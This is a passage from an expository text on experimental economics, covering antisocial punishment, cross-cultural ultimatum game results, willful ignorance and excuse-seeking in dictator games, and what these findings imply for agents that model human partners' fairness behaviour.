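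This evidence is weaker than the large number of individual decisions suggests. The 16 cities are in only 15 countries, so each country-level measure can take at most 15 values, yet the regressions treated groups as the independent observations. Other national differences also correlate with antisocial punishment, including income per head, democracy and individualism, and Sylwester and colleagues consider it difficult to tell which of them matter. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that antisocial punishment could also be a cause of weak institutions rather than a result.

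The differences between countries do show up in other experiments, several of which Sylwester and colleagues review. In 2009, Gächter and Herrmann found more antisocial punishment in Russia than in Switzerland, even though their participants played only once. Participants in both countries accurately predicted how much there would be. The option to punish raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Russia, mainly because the highest contributors gave less. In 2012, Ellingsen and colleagues found that American and Romanian students cooperated about equally without punishment, but that Romanians often punished cooperators when they could.

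The effect of punishment also depends on the design of the game. In the 16-city study, punishment raised cooperation in both Boston and Chengdu. In a study by other researchers, pairs of players chose in each round between cooperating, defecting and punishing, and the option to punish raised cooperation in Boston but not in Beijing. A single "antisocial punishment rate" for a country would therefore be a poor guide to what its people do in a different game.

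### Why inequity aversion does not explain it

Suppose there are only two players, and the punisher pays 1 while the target loses 3. The target's payoff falls by 2 relative to the punisher's. If the target is ahead by at least 2, this narrows the gap, and the punisher's Fehr–Schmidt utility changes by

−1 + 2α

Punishing is worthwhile if α is above 1/2. If the target is level or behind, the same point widens the punisher's lead by 2, and utility changes by

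−1 − 2β

This is positive only if β is below −1/2.

An antisocial punisher is in the second situation. Both players get the same amount from the project, so whoever contributed less is ahead by the difference in contributions. If you gave 5 tokens and the other player gave 15, you are ahead by 10, and punishing them once puts you ahead by 12. This lowers your utility by 1.5 if β = 0.25, and by the 1 token you spent if β = 0. To want to punish, you would have to value each extra token of lead at more than half a token of your own money, and the model rules out this kind of spite.

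In a group of four, even spite of this kind doesn't give a free rider who is ahead of all three others a reason to punish one of them. Punishing increases the free rider's lead over the target by 2 tokens but reduces the lead over each of the other two by 1. The total lead stays the same and the free rider ends up a token poorer, whatever the value of β.

The same problem arises for a lone contributor who punishes a free rider. The punisher narrows the gap to the free rider by 2 but falls 1 behind each of the other two contributors. At this price, inequity aversion can explain such punishment only if several contributors take part. If all three share the cost of bringing the free rider down to their own level, none of them gains by refusing to pay their share as long as α + β is above 3/2. Fehr and Schmidt's type with α = 1 and β = 0.6 barely meets that condition.

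Inequity aversion can explain one kind of antisocial punishment. Players punish simultaneously, so a low contributor who expects punishment may also expect to end up behind. Someone who gave 15 while the others gave 20 starts 5 tokens ahead, and three punishment points would leave them 4 behind. They might then punish a contributor because they dislike having less. This explanation is most plausible when contributions differ only slightly, since someone who gave nothing while the others gave 20 would have to expect at least seven points to end up behind.

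### Why people punish contributors

Revenge is the motive for antisocial punishment with the most direct evidence. Herrmann and colleagues found that the more punishment people had received in one round, the more they punished antisocially in the next. The effect was highly significant across all cities together and in seven of them separately. People could not see who had punished them, but they could guess, since high contributors are the most likely to punish free riders. An agent that contributes generously may therefore be punished for punishment that other contributors gave out, even if it never punishes anyone. If it punishes free riders, it gives them a reason to take revenge.

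Revenge for earlier punishment can't fully explain antisocial punishment. Bryson and colleagues point out that it occurs in the first round, before anybody has received a punishment point, and the Russians who played only once had no earlier round to avenge. Some people may retaliate in advance against those they expect to punish them. Fehr and Gächter list this and simple mistakes among the possible reasons that emerged from a questionnaire after their experiment. Mistakes can only add to punishment, because nobody can assign fewer than zero points.

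Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression driven by competition for status. If people punish to get ahead of a rival, they should do it less when it costs them as much as it costs the target. In a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, antisocial punishment disappeared at equal cost. But in Egas and Riedl's study of Dutch speakers around the world, it made up 28% of all punishment when punishing was cheap for the punisher and around 20% at equal cost. It still made up 13% when punishing cost the punisher three times as much as the target, even though nobody can improve their relative earnings at that price.

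Competition over earnings also predicts the wrong targets for punishment. The highest contributor in a group already earns the least before punishment, so a free rider who wants to protect a high rank should punish other free riders. An agent would be fairly safe from such rivals if it contributed everything, and in more danger if it contributed the same amount as one of them, because a single point would break the tie in earnings.

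Status might instead mean a reputation for being dangerous to provoke. Bryson and colleagues simulated populations in which players with higher payoffs had more offspring, and antisocial punishment never succeeded unless punishers received some extra benefit. They suggest that this benefit is status, but the simulations show only that some benefit is needed. Players in the experiments punished anonymously, so they couldn't gain status from it and were at most following a habit that benefits them elsewhere.

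Low contributors may also resent people who make them look bad, which psychologists call do-gooder derogation. Sylwester and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Parks and Stone in which American participants voted to expel not only the most selfish group members but also those who gave a lot and used little of what the group produced. But in most of the 16 cities, people punished a contributor less the more that person had given, the opposite of what we would expect if resentment were the main motive for antisocial punishment. Resentful people should also want to scold contributors, yet when Masclet and colleagues let players express disapproval without affecting anyone's earnings, the players did not direct it at contributors. Resentment probably explains some cases, and an agent that wants to avoid it could contribute slightly more than the others rather than everything.

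Some antisocial punishment may be an attempt to make the target contribute more. A low contributor can punish the second-lowest contributor to make them give more, while continuing to free ride. Sylwester and colleagues report that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not reduce their contributions afterwards, so the tactic does not seem to backfire everywhere. An agent that responds to every punishment by contributing more would reward this tactic.

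Suspicion of outsiders could explain why people welcome a generous act in one place but not in another. The students were all strangers, and those who cooperate mainly within close networks may have seen the other players as outsiders. Consistent with this, Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries that score as collectivist, meaning that social life centers on close-knit groups. Chengdu fits this pattern poorly, because psychologists usually class China as collectivist, yet students there punished contributors less than students in Zurich did.

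Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr tested group membership more directly in an experiment in Papua New Guinea. One person divided a sum with a recipient, and an observer could pay to punish the divider. Sylwester and colleagues report that antisocial punishment was most common when the observer and the recipient belonged to the same group and the divider did not. On this account, an agent that people see as an outsider cannot protect itself by giving more, because they may read its generosity as an attempt to dominate them. It would first have to be accepted into the group.

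## How fairness and rejection vary across societies

The 16-city study covered many countries, but all its participants were undergraduates, as in most earlier experiments. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% on average, most often 15%, and responders rejected only one of 21 offers. No student population had played this way. Henrich and other researchers then ran the game in small-scale societies around the world to find out whether the Machiguenga or the students were the exception.

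### Offers and rejections in small-scale societies

The first round covered 15 societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders, whale hunters and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller account with some corrected figures. People played once, for at least a day's wages, without learning who their partner was. The table shows nine of the societies.

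| Society | Mean offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Mapuche (Chile) | 34% | 2 of 31 | 2 of 12 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
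| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Students usually offer 40 to 45% on average. The highest mean offer, 57%, came from the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. (They aren't in the table because the experimenter made up the offers that responders there saw.)

The Aché rejected no offers, but they had little reason to, since most offers were close to half. The Tsimane also accepted every offer, even though almost half were 30% or less. Only five offers were 20% or less, however, and if 45% of Tsimane would have rejected such an offer, all five would still be accepted about one time in 20.

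A second round of experiments avoided this problem by asking each responder in advance which offers they would accept. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports on 1,762 adults in 15 populations, most of them new to the project. In every population, rejections became more common as offers fell from half toward zero. Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10%, but the rate was below 15% in five populations, including the Tsimane, and above 60% in four others. A selfish proposer who knew the local rejection rates would have offered 10% in eight populations and 50% in two.

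Actual proposers were mostly more generous than that. The Tsimane offered 37%, even though responders accepted every offer. Risk aversion is unlikely to explain such caution, since the experimenters measured risk preferences among the Mapuche and the Sangu of Tanzania and found that both were risk-seeking. Henrich and colleagues suggest instead that proposers were pessimistic about rejections they had never observed. That can't fully explain the offers in Ecuador, where the experimenter paired Quichua and Achuar players at random. Proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders, yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%.

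The researchers think people treated the unfamiliar game like something they knew from daily life. The Orma named the public goods game after the *harambee*, a collection for roads or schools, and contributed 58% on average. Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find and divide, while Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home. These parallels are plausible, but the researchers drew them after seeing the results, and someone who knows a society well can probably find a parallel for almost any result. The experimenter had also explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to how they divide the fat of hunted animals.

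### Rejecting generous offers

The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. In much of New Guinea, accepting a gift, even an unsolicited one, creates an obligation to repay it when and how the giver chooses. Large gifts also put the receiver in a subordinate position, so people often refuse them. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players brought this attitude to the game, even though an anonymous proposer could not have collected the debt.

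In the second round, responders in 6 of the 14 non-student populations became more likely to reject as offers rose from 50% toward 100%. In two populations, about half or more of the responders rejected an offer of the whole sum. Other researchers have reported similar refusals in Russia and China.

*Supporting Online Material for Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) found no evidence that these people rejected generous offers because they misunderstood the game. Players with less schooling were no more likely to reject such offers, and neither were players who had needed more examples to understand the rules. In interviews, those who had refused could explain the game correctly and gave reasons such as "it was too much."

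The second-round figures may still overstate how often people would turn down a generous offer in practice. Responders had to decide about offers that hardly anyone makes, so saying no to 100% of the sum was very unlikely to lose them any money. This concern doesn't apply to the Au and Gnau in the first round, who turned down real offers.

### Markets, religion and community size

Henrich and colleagues ranked the first 15 societies on two scales. One measured how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperation beyond the family. The other, market integration, combined trade frequency, settlement size and political complexity. Societies that ranked higher on either scale made higher offers, and the two scales together accounted for 47% of the variation in mean offers. The 2001 report, which used a simpler measure of market integration, put the figure at 68%. Such estimates can easily change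 a lot when there are fewer than 20 data points.

The rankings were also subjective. The field researchers stood in a line and swapped places with their neighbors until everyone agreed on the order. For the second round, the team measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it buys. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich et al. (2010) found that offers were 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for every 20 points of market integration. That is a difference of 10 to 17 points between a community that buys none of its food and one that buys all of it.

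Christians and Muslims offered about 6 to 10 points more than people who followed a local religion or none, though the evidence was weaker in the dictator game. The comparison depends on relatively few populations, because in 8 of the 15 every participant was Christian or Muslim, and none of the Hadza participants were.

Henrich and his coauthors argue that trade with strangers requires norms of fairness that extend beyond family and friends, and that world religions help sustain these norms. They also expected larger communities to punish more. In a small village, a bad reputation may be enough to discourage unfairness, but reputations are harder to track as a community grows. Their data match this prediction, and the most demanding responders were in two Kenyan populations, the Gusii and the Maragoli, whose communities average about 4,000 people.

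The pattern has clear exceptions. The Samburu of Kenya live in communities of about 2,000, yet few reject an offer of 10%. *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010) found that smaller societies give less in the dictator game but are no less likely to reject ultimatum offers. Five of its six authors also worked on the paper that linked community size to punishment.

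People who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade, so none of this shows that markets make people fairer. Henrich and colleagues admit that they cannot tell which came first. Their results within societies also suggest that buying and selling does not simply make the people who do it fairer. In most of the groups they studied, people who worked for wages offered no more than others, and Tsimane villages close to the market town were no more generous than remote ones. Markets may still shape a norm shared by a whole society, including members who rarely trade, but an unmeasured difference between the societies could also explain the results.

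### Could the experiments have created the differences?

The sums in the first round ranged from one day's wages to ten, but this is unlikely to explain much of the difference between societies. The size of the sum mattered little in the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, and the differences were still large in the second round, where the sum was one day's wages everywhere.

Framing is a more serious concern. Besides the comparison with dividing fat, one researcher invited the Achuar and Quichua to play by calling a *minga*, a gathering for communal work. Among students, presenting the ultimatum game as a sale by a monopolist can change the mean offer by about 10 percentage points. That effect is large, but it is less than half of the range in mean offers across the 15 societies, and most of the researchers described the game in abstract terms. The *minga* invitation also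 can't explain the gap between the Achuar and the Quichua, since both groups received it.

The experimenters often knew the participants well, which might have made people want to look generous. Henrich used the same procedure with three groups, and mean offers were 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche and 48% among graduate students in Los Angeles who knew him. A wish to impress him would have to be much weaker in Peru than in California to produce these offers. How long an experimenter had spent in the field was also not consistently related to offers. Henrich and colleagues still don't rule out that differences between experimenters explain some of the variation. The second round used fixed scripts and comprehension tests, and largely reproduced the earlier findings for the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane.

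### Children in seven societies

If people learn fairness norms from their society, differences between societies should appear as children grow up. In 2015, Peter Blake and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies* (Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues, 2023) describes the game the children played and reanalyzes the data. One child sees an allocation of treats, such as four for themselves and one for the other child, and decides whether both receive their share or both get nothing.

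In all seven societies, children came to reject allocations that gave them less than the other child, but children in only three regularly rejected allocations that gave them more. That second behavior appeared at about age 9 in the United States and Canada and 10 in Uganda, according to Science News' *Culture shapes sense of fairness*. Blake's team speculated that contact with Western teachers and researchers had influenced the Ugandan children.

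The Fehr–Schmidt model can explain the first behavior, just as it explains rejections of low ultimatum offers, but not the second. Accepting four treats when the other child gets one has a utility of 4 − 3β, which is negative only if β is above 4/3. The model limits β to values below 1, so it predicts that these children would accept. Besides disliking being ahead, they may have wanted to look like good partners, as Blake's team suggested for the Western children.

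A child might also accept an unequal allocation out of haste or a habit of saying yes. To separate these from preferences, Amir and colleagues used a model that estimates each from the children's choices and how long they took. They concluded that the differences between societies mostly reflect how much children value accepting or rejecting the allocation.

### The WEIRD critique

In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out that much research on human behavior relies on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who may be a poor guide to everyone else. Amir and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which more than 90% of samples in developmental science still came from WEIRD societies, which have less than 5% of the world's population.

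Economists have also relied mostly on students. The same limitation applies to testing agents with people. An agent that scores well with students or online workers in one country may not score well with anyone else.

WEIRD is a crude label, however. Students reject more often than people in most of the 15 small-scale societies, but less often than the Hadza, Au and Gnau. In the second round, differences between populations accounted for about a third of the variation in the lowest offers people would accept, and differences among people within the same population accounted for the rest.

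### Playing by another society's acceptance curve

Suppose an agent learns to make ultimatum offers to the Tsimane and then plays with the Gusii. Henrich and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of the lowest offer that people in each population would accept. These are 6.67% and 5.40 for the Tsimane, and 38% and 5.77 for the Gusii. Since responders answered in steps of 10%, only one set of answers fits the Tsimane figures, and only three fit the Gusii figures. This gives the following acceptance curves, with returns to the proposer out of a sum of 100:

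| Offer | Tsimane who accept | Return with Tsimane | Gusii who accept | Return with Gusii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 87 | 0% | 0 |
| 20 | 100% | 80 | 0–8% | 0–6 |
| 30 | 100% | 70 | 12–28% | 8–20 |
| 40 | 100% | 60 | 92–100% | 55–60 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 50 |

An agent trained with the Tsimane offers 10 and earns 87 per game there. The same offer earns nothing with the Gusii, where an offer of 40 would earn 55 to 60, so the agent's generalization gap is 55 to 60. An agent trained with the Gusii offers 40. With the Tsimane, it earns 60 instead of the 87 it could have earned, a gap of 27.

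Offering too little loses more than offering too much, because a rejected offer earns nothing. An agent that doesn't know which group it is facing should therefore offer 40 unless it is at least two-thirds sure that its partner is Tsimane. The same threshold applies to the share of Tsimane data when an agent is trained on a mixture of both groups. If half the data came from each, the agent would learn to offer 40 to everyone, which is right for the Gusii but more than it needs to offer the Tsimane.

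This agent has the wrong average, which a little experience can correct. Nearly all Tsimane accept an offer of 10 and no Gusii do, so the agent can tell almost for certain from one reply to that offer which group its partner belongs to.

More experience may not help an agent whose model leaves out a kind of behavior. The Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea would accept offers between 24% and 84% on average, so an offer can be too high as well as too low. Many models of responders assume that raising an offer never makes rejection more likely. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, for example, responders accept every offer of half or more.

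If an agent fitted such a model to data from the Au and Gnau, the rejections of high offers would largely cancel out the rejections of low ones. The fitted curve would be almost flat, with an acceptance rate of about two-thirds at every offer size. The agent would therefore offer as little as possible, even though responders rejected four of the seven offers of 20% or less.

A selfish proposer that accurately predicts rejection rates for offers up to half loses nothing by mispredicting them for higher offers, because it has no reason to offer more than half. The mistake matters for an agent that aims to be generous or that raises its offer after every rejection. If a Sursurunga partner rejected an offer of 90%, the second kind of agent would offer 100% next.

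## Whether fairness is a stable preference: excuses and audiences

An agent that has learned a group's acceptance curve can rely on it later only if the group keeps reacting to the same split in the same way. Models such as Fehr and Schmidt's imply that it will, because they assume a person's utility depends only on who gets what. Under these models, someone who gives up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more would do so again tomorrow, regardless of who is watching or how the choice is presented.

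Experimenters can test whether fairness is a stable preference by keeping the payoffs the same and changing something else. Dictator games work well for this because the recipient can't reject the offer and has done nothing that calls for kindness or anger in return.

### Choosing not to know

In the baseline game of *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), dictators chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid both players $5. About 74% chose B.

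In the hidden-payoff treatment, dictators still saw that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but not what the recipient would get. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both players. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click. When A hurt the recipient, only 37% of dictators chose B.

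A fixed dislike of being ahead cannot explain this drop. With visible payoffs, a Fehr–Schmidt dictator chooses B if 5 is greater than 6 − 5β, that is, if β is above 0.2. With hidden payoffs, the same dictator gets an average utility of 5.5 − 0.5β by looking first and 6 − 3β by choosing A blindly. Looking is also better when β is above 0.2, so everyone who would choose B in the visible game should click the button. In Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, 70% of people have a β above that value. This is close to the share who chose B when payoffs were visible but almost twice the share who chose it when payoffs were hidden.

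Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. They used the term "moral wiggle room" for situations that let people act selfishly without seeing themselves as selfish. Avoiding information to have an excuse for acting selfishly is called willful ignorance.

But some dictators may simply not have bothered to click, or may have wanted to finish sooner. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment*, removed these explanations by having dictators open one of two folders, one that showed the recipient's payoffs and one that did not. Both took the same effort. Dictators also took their money from envelopes in private, so that not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. The results were similar:

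| Experiment | Chose B, payoffs visible | Chose B, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 37% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 83% | 45% |

Larson and Capra's percentages imply that each group had only nine dictators, and that seven chose B when payoffs were visible and two when they were hidden. Their reported p-value of 0.028 fits a one-sided test, while a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.06. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides much stronger evidence because its replication covers 213 people, although the recipient was a children's hospital instead of another participant.

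The average effect across the literature is smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points when people could avoid it. If the people who looked acted as they would have with the information in plain view, about four in ten of those who avoided it would have been altruistic had they known, and the rest would have been selfish anyway.

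Small changes in the setup can also matter a lot. Lind and colleagues followed the original design closely, but 78% of their dictators chose to look, and selfish choices were not significantly more common than in the baseline. So an agent can't apply a single rate of willful ignorance to every situation.

### Shared responsibility and other excuses

Dana, Weber and Kuang tried two more ways of giving dictators an excuse. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes one of these, the multiple-dictator treatment, with two dictators, Alice and Bob, and a recipient, Cindy. Cindy gets $1 only if Alice and Bob both choose the selfish option, so either can guarantee her $5. Yet each was much more likely to choose selfishly than a dictator who decided alone.

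This is weaker evidence against inequity aversion than it looks. In a group of three, the Fehr–Schmidt model averages the gaps to the other two players. Alice and Bob earn the same amount, so a lead of $5 over Cindy counts half as much as in a two-player game. A dictator therefore needs a β above 0.4, rather than 0.2, to choose the fair option. With Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, the share of fair choices would fall from 70% to 40% even if nobody were looking for an excuse. Alice may also expect Bob to choose fairly, in which case her own choice changes nothing.

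The plausible-deniability treatment is harder to explain this way. A computer could cut the dictator off at a random moment and make the choice itself, and the recipient couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. A dictator who wanted the fair outcome only had to decide quickly. Dana and colleagues still found significantly less generous behavior than in the baseline.

Ahumada and colleagues also repeated two experiments on other kinds of excuse. Exley found in 2015 that people value a risky donation less when the alternative is money for themselves than when it is a certain donation. The difference was 9.8 percentage points of the full amount in her experiment and 4.7 in the replication. Di Tella and colleagues found that people who could take more from a partner were more likely to believe the partner had behaved corruptly, even though the partner did not know how much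 they could take. That difference was 32.5 percentage points in the original experiment and 22.5 in the replication.

People who used one kind of excuse were no more likely to use another. Consistently selfish people were easier to recognize across tasks. The comparisons in the replication cover only 66 and 35 people, too few to rule out a modest link between excuses, but Exley's larger original sample shows no sign of one either. An agent that has seen a partner avoid information therefore has little basis for predicting that the same partner will use risk as an excuse.

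### Paying to avoid the choice

Some people will pay to get out of a dictator game. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students to divide $10 with an anonymous recipient. After the students had decided, but before the recipient heard about the game, the experimenters offered each student $9 to leave. If a student accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game.

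A dictator who cares only about payoffs should refuse this offer, since a selfish one would prefer to keep all $10 and a generous one would prefer to keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the experiment. In another version, recipients received any gift as an unexplained addition to their pay for an earlier task, so they never learned of the game even if the dictator stayed. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave in that version.

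What the recipient would know clearly mattered. To capture this, Dana, Cain and Dawes suggested a utility function that includes expectations:

U = X − m − a × |μ − m|

Here X is the sum, m is the gift, μ is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a is how much the dictator minds departing from that expectation. Suppose X is 10 and μ is 5. Keeping everything yields a utility of 10 − 5a and giving half yields 5, so people with a above 1 give half. Leaving yields 9 with no penalty, because the recipient doesn't know about the game and so expects no gift. Everyone with a above 0.2 should therefore leave, including everyone who would otherwise give half.

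That prediction goes too far. In the two versions where the recipient would learn of the game, 43 dictators had planned to give something, and 26 of them stayed in the game and gave it. More than half of the dictators also gave something when the recipient would never know where the money came from. The average gift was $1.79 in that version and $2.67 in the comparable ordinary game, but the difference was not statistically significant in these small groups. Some of these dictators probably cared about the recipient, though some may have wanted to look good to the experimenters who handed out the money.

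John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) instead changed the options, letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. Fewer dictators then gave anything, although they could still make all the same gifts. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, anyone who prefers giving half to giving nothing ranks taking below both, so adding the option to take should not stop them from giving. As in the mini-ultimatum games, people seem to judge a choice partly by the alternatives. Giving nothing is the meanest option in an ordinary dictator game, but it can look decent when taking is possible.

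### Who is watching

Dictators usually give less when the experimenters cannot trace a choice to them, and split evenly far more often when they meet the recipient face to face. In 2009, James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim proposed a model in which people differ in how much they care about fairness, but all want an audience to think they care a lot. A gift of 45% would make a dictator look less fair than someone who gives half, so people who would give 45% in private give half instead. This could explain why many dictators give exactly half while few give slightly less.

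In their experiment, a computer sometimes overrode the dictator and gave the recipient a fixed amount, either nothing or very little. Recipients knew how likely this was but not whether it had happened. As an override became more likely, more dictators chose the computer's amount themselves and fewer gave half. When that amount was $1, many gave $1 to make their choice look like the computer's, although a dictator who cared about neither appearances nor the recipient would have kept it.

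Ockenfels and Werner (2012), as Spiekermann describes, found similar hiding outside the laboratory. On the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*, 701 members of the public said how they would divide €1,000 and €3,000 as dictators. When dividing €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 if the recipient would not learn the total, compared with 2.6% if the recipient would. A gift of €500 looks like an equal split of €1,000. The difference is statistically significant, but it involves only about one person in twenty.

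Psychologists have also claimed that a picture of eyes is enough to make people more generous. Haley and Fessler reported in 2005 that stylized eyes on a computer screen increased giving in a dictator game. Many similar studies followed, with mixed results. In 2017, Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses, one of how much people gave and one of whether they gave anything, and found no reliable effect on either. There is much better evidence that people care about real observers.

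An audience may matter less once someone has placed trust in a person, but it can still matter. In a trust game, one player hands over money in the hope that the other, the trustee, will return some. Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, found that more trustees kept the money when the other player could not see the betrayal, even though the payoffs were identical. In 2014, however, van der Weele and colleagues gave second movers in a similar game the plausible-deniability excuse, and it did not change how the second movers behaved. An excuse may weaken the desire to repay a favor less than it weakens the desire to be generous to a stranger.

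### Responders who know less or can do less

Proposers in an ultimatum game can also make a low offer look fair by acting as if the sum were small. Suppose the sum is either 10 or 25, with equal probability, and only the proposer knows which. An offer of 5 could then be half of the sum or a fifth of it. Güth, Huck and Ockenfels (1996) found that some proposers with the large sum offer about half of the small one, although Spiekermann cautions that this has had surprisingly little rigorous testing.

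The Fehr–Schmidt model can explain why such an offer might succeed. A responder who knows that the sum is 25 is behind by 15 and accepts 5 only if α is below 1/3. If the responder thinks sums of 10 and 25 are equally likely, the expected gap is 7.5, and α only has to be below 2/3. With Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, 30% of responders would accept 5 out of a known 25, 60% would accept it if they were unsure of the sum, and everyone would accept it out of a known 10. Responders' tastes are the same in all three cases and only their information differs, so hidden sums don't cleanly test whether tastes are fixed. They do show that an acceptance curve must account for what responders know, and an agent could exploit their ignorance of the sum.

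The impunity game is a much harder test for inequity aversion. It works like an ultimatum game, except that the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does. If a responder rejects 2 out of 10, the proposer still keeps 8, so the gap grows from 6 to 8. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting is still worth 2 − 6α, but rejecting is worth −8α instead of 0, so nobody should ever reject.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that a substantial minority of responders still rejected unfair offers in this game. They rejected them about as often when the proposer would never find out, so they can't all have wanted to send a message. Yamagishi's group suggested that anger commits people to refusing unfair treatment whatever the consequences, and that this helps protect their integrity and reputation in the long run. But responders rejected unfair offers less often than in the ultimatum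 game, so people probably reject low offers there partly because doing so harms the proposer.

These rejections don't affect a selfish proposer's earnings, but they matter to an agent that wants its partner to end up with some money. If the agent offers 2 because it expects everyone to accept free money, its partner may reject the offer and leave with nothing.

### Outcomes, image or norms

The simplest account is that people have preferences over outcomes. A partner model based on it would need data on everyone's payoffs and estimates of a few parameters per person, such as α and β. If some payoffs are hidden, it would also need an estimate of what the partner believes about them. This account can explain generosity when nobody is watching, but not why people pay to leave a game or reject money when doing so makes the outcome more unequal.

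A concern for image explains the paid exits and Andreoni and Bernheim's results much better. To predict such behavior, an agent would need to know who will see the result, whether those people can trace it to the partner, and what the partner thinks they expect. Even that might not be enough, because seven of Larson and Capra's nine baseline dictators chose the fair option although nobody could trace it to them. If they were protecting an image, it was probably their image of themselves, which an agent can't observe directly. The agent could at least record what the partner knew and what they chose not to find out.

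People may also follow norms about what one should do in a given situation. In 2013, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber expressed this as

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ × N(a)

where V is the value of the money π(a) that action a brings, N(a) is how socially appropriate people consider the action, and γ is how much the person cares about that. The obvious danger is that a researcher could invent a norm to fit any result. Krupka and Weber therefore measured N separately. They asked people to rate how appropriate each action was and paid them if their rating matched the most common one in their group, so that raters had a reason to report the shared view and not their own.

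One study compared an ordinary dictator game with one in which both players started with equal amounts and the dictator could take from the recipient. Raters considered taking everything less appropriate than giving nothing, even though the final payoffs were the same. Dictators also left recipients with more on average in the game with taking. A partner model based on norms would need to include who had the money at the start, how the group rates each action, and all the available options, even those that nobody chooses.

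Norms could also explain some willful ignorance. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help someone. Such a person could leave the recipient's payoffs hidden, choose A and feel they had broken no rule. Their preference for fairness would be real but narrower than one would infer from the baseline game.

But people do not always agree on the norm. In an ultimatum experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2013), which Spiekermann also describes, proposers could offer an equal split of $10, offer $2, or let a coin toss decide between the two. The coin toss favors the proposer on average, and 81% of proposers considered it fair. Proposers estimated that 76% of receivers would call it fair, but only 51% did. An agent that learned the norm only from proposers would expect far more receivers to approve of the coin toss than actually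 do.

An agent's earnings can depend on which of these accounts it believes. Suppose an agent is the recipient in the hidden-payoff game, its interests conflict with the dictator's, and people treat it as they treated Dana, Weber and Kuang's human recipients. It would earn an average of 0.74 × $5 + 0.26 × $1 = $3.96 with visible payoffs and $2.48 with hidden payoffs. It would therefore gain about $1.48 per game by putting its payoffs where the dictator can't avoid seeing them. An agent that believed people have a fixed taste for fair outcomes would expect no gain from this, because it would expect every fair-minded dictator to look anyway.

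## Learning as an alternative explanation of ultimatum behavior

Accounts based on outcomes, image and norms all explain a rejection by something the responder wants besides money. Some game theorists have proposed a simpler explanation, that people try things and repeat what pays. In the ultimatum game, this kind of learning can lead proposers to make generous offers and responders to refuse low ones, even if nobody cares about fairness.

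The argument starts from the unequal losses when a low offer is refused. If a proposer offers 1 out of 10 and the responder refuses, the responder loses 1 and the proposer loses 9. This gives the proposer a strong reason to make a different offer, but gives the responder little reason to start accepting. Once proposers have raised their offers, responders lose almost nothing by refusing low ones, because such offers are now rare. If only one offer in twenty is as low as 1, a responder who always refuses it loses 0.05 per game on average.

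But responders could also yield before proposers do. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues describe repeated play as moving toward a fair or a selfish outcome depending on which player yields first. Researchers use models of learning to try to work out when each player yields.

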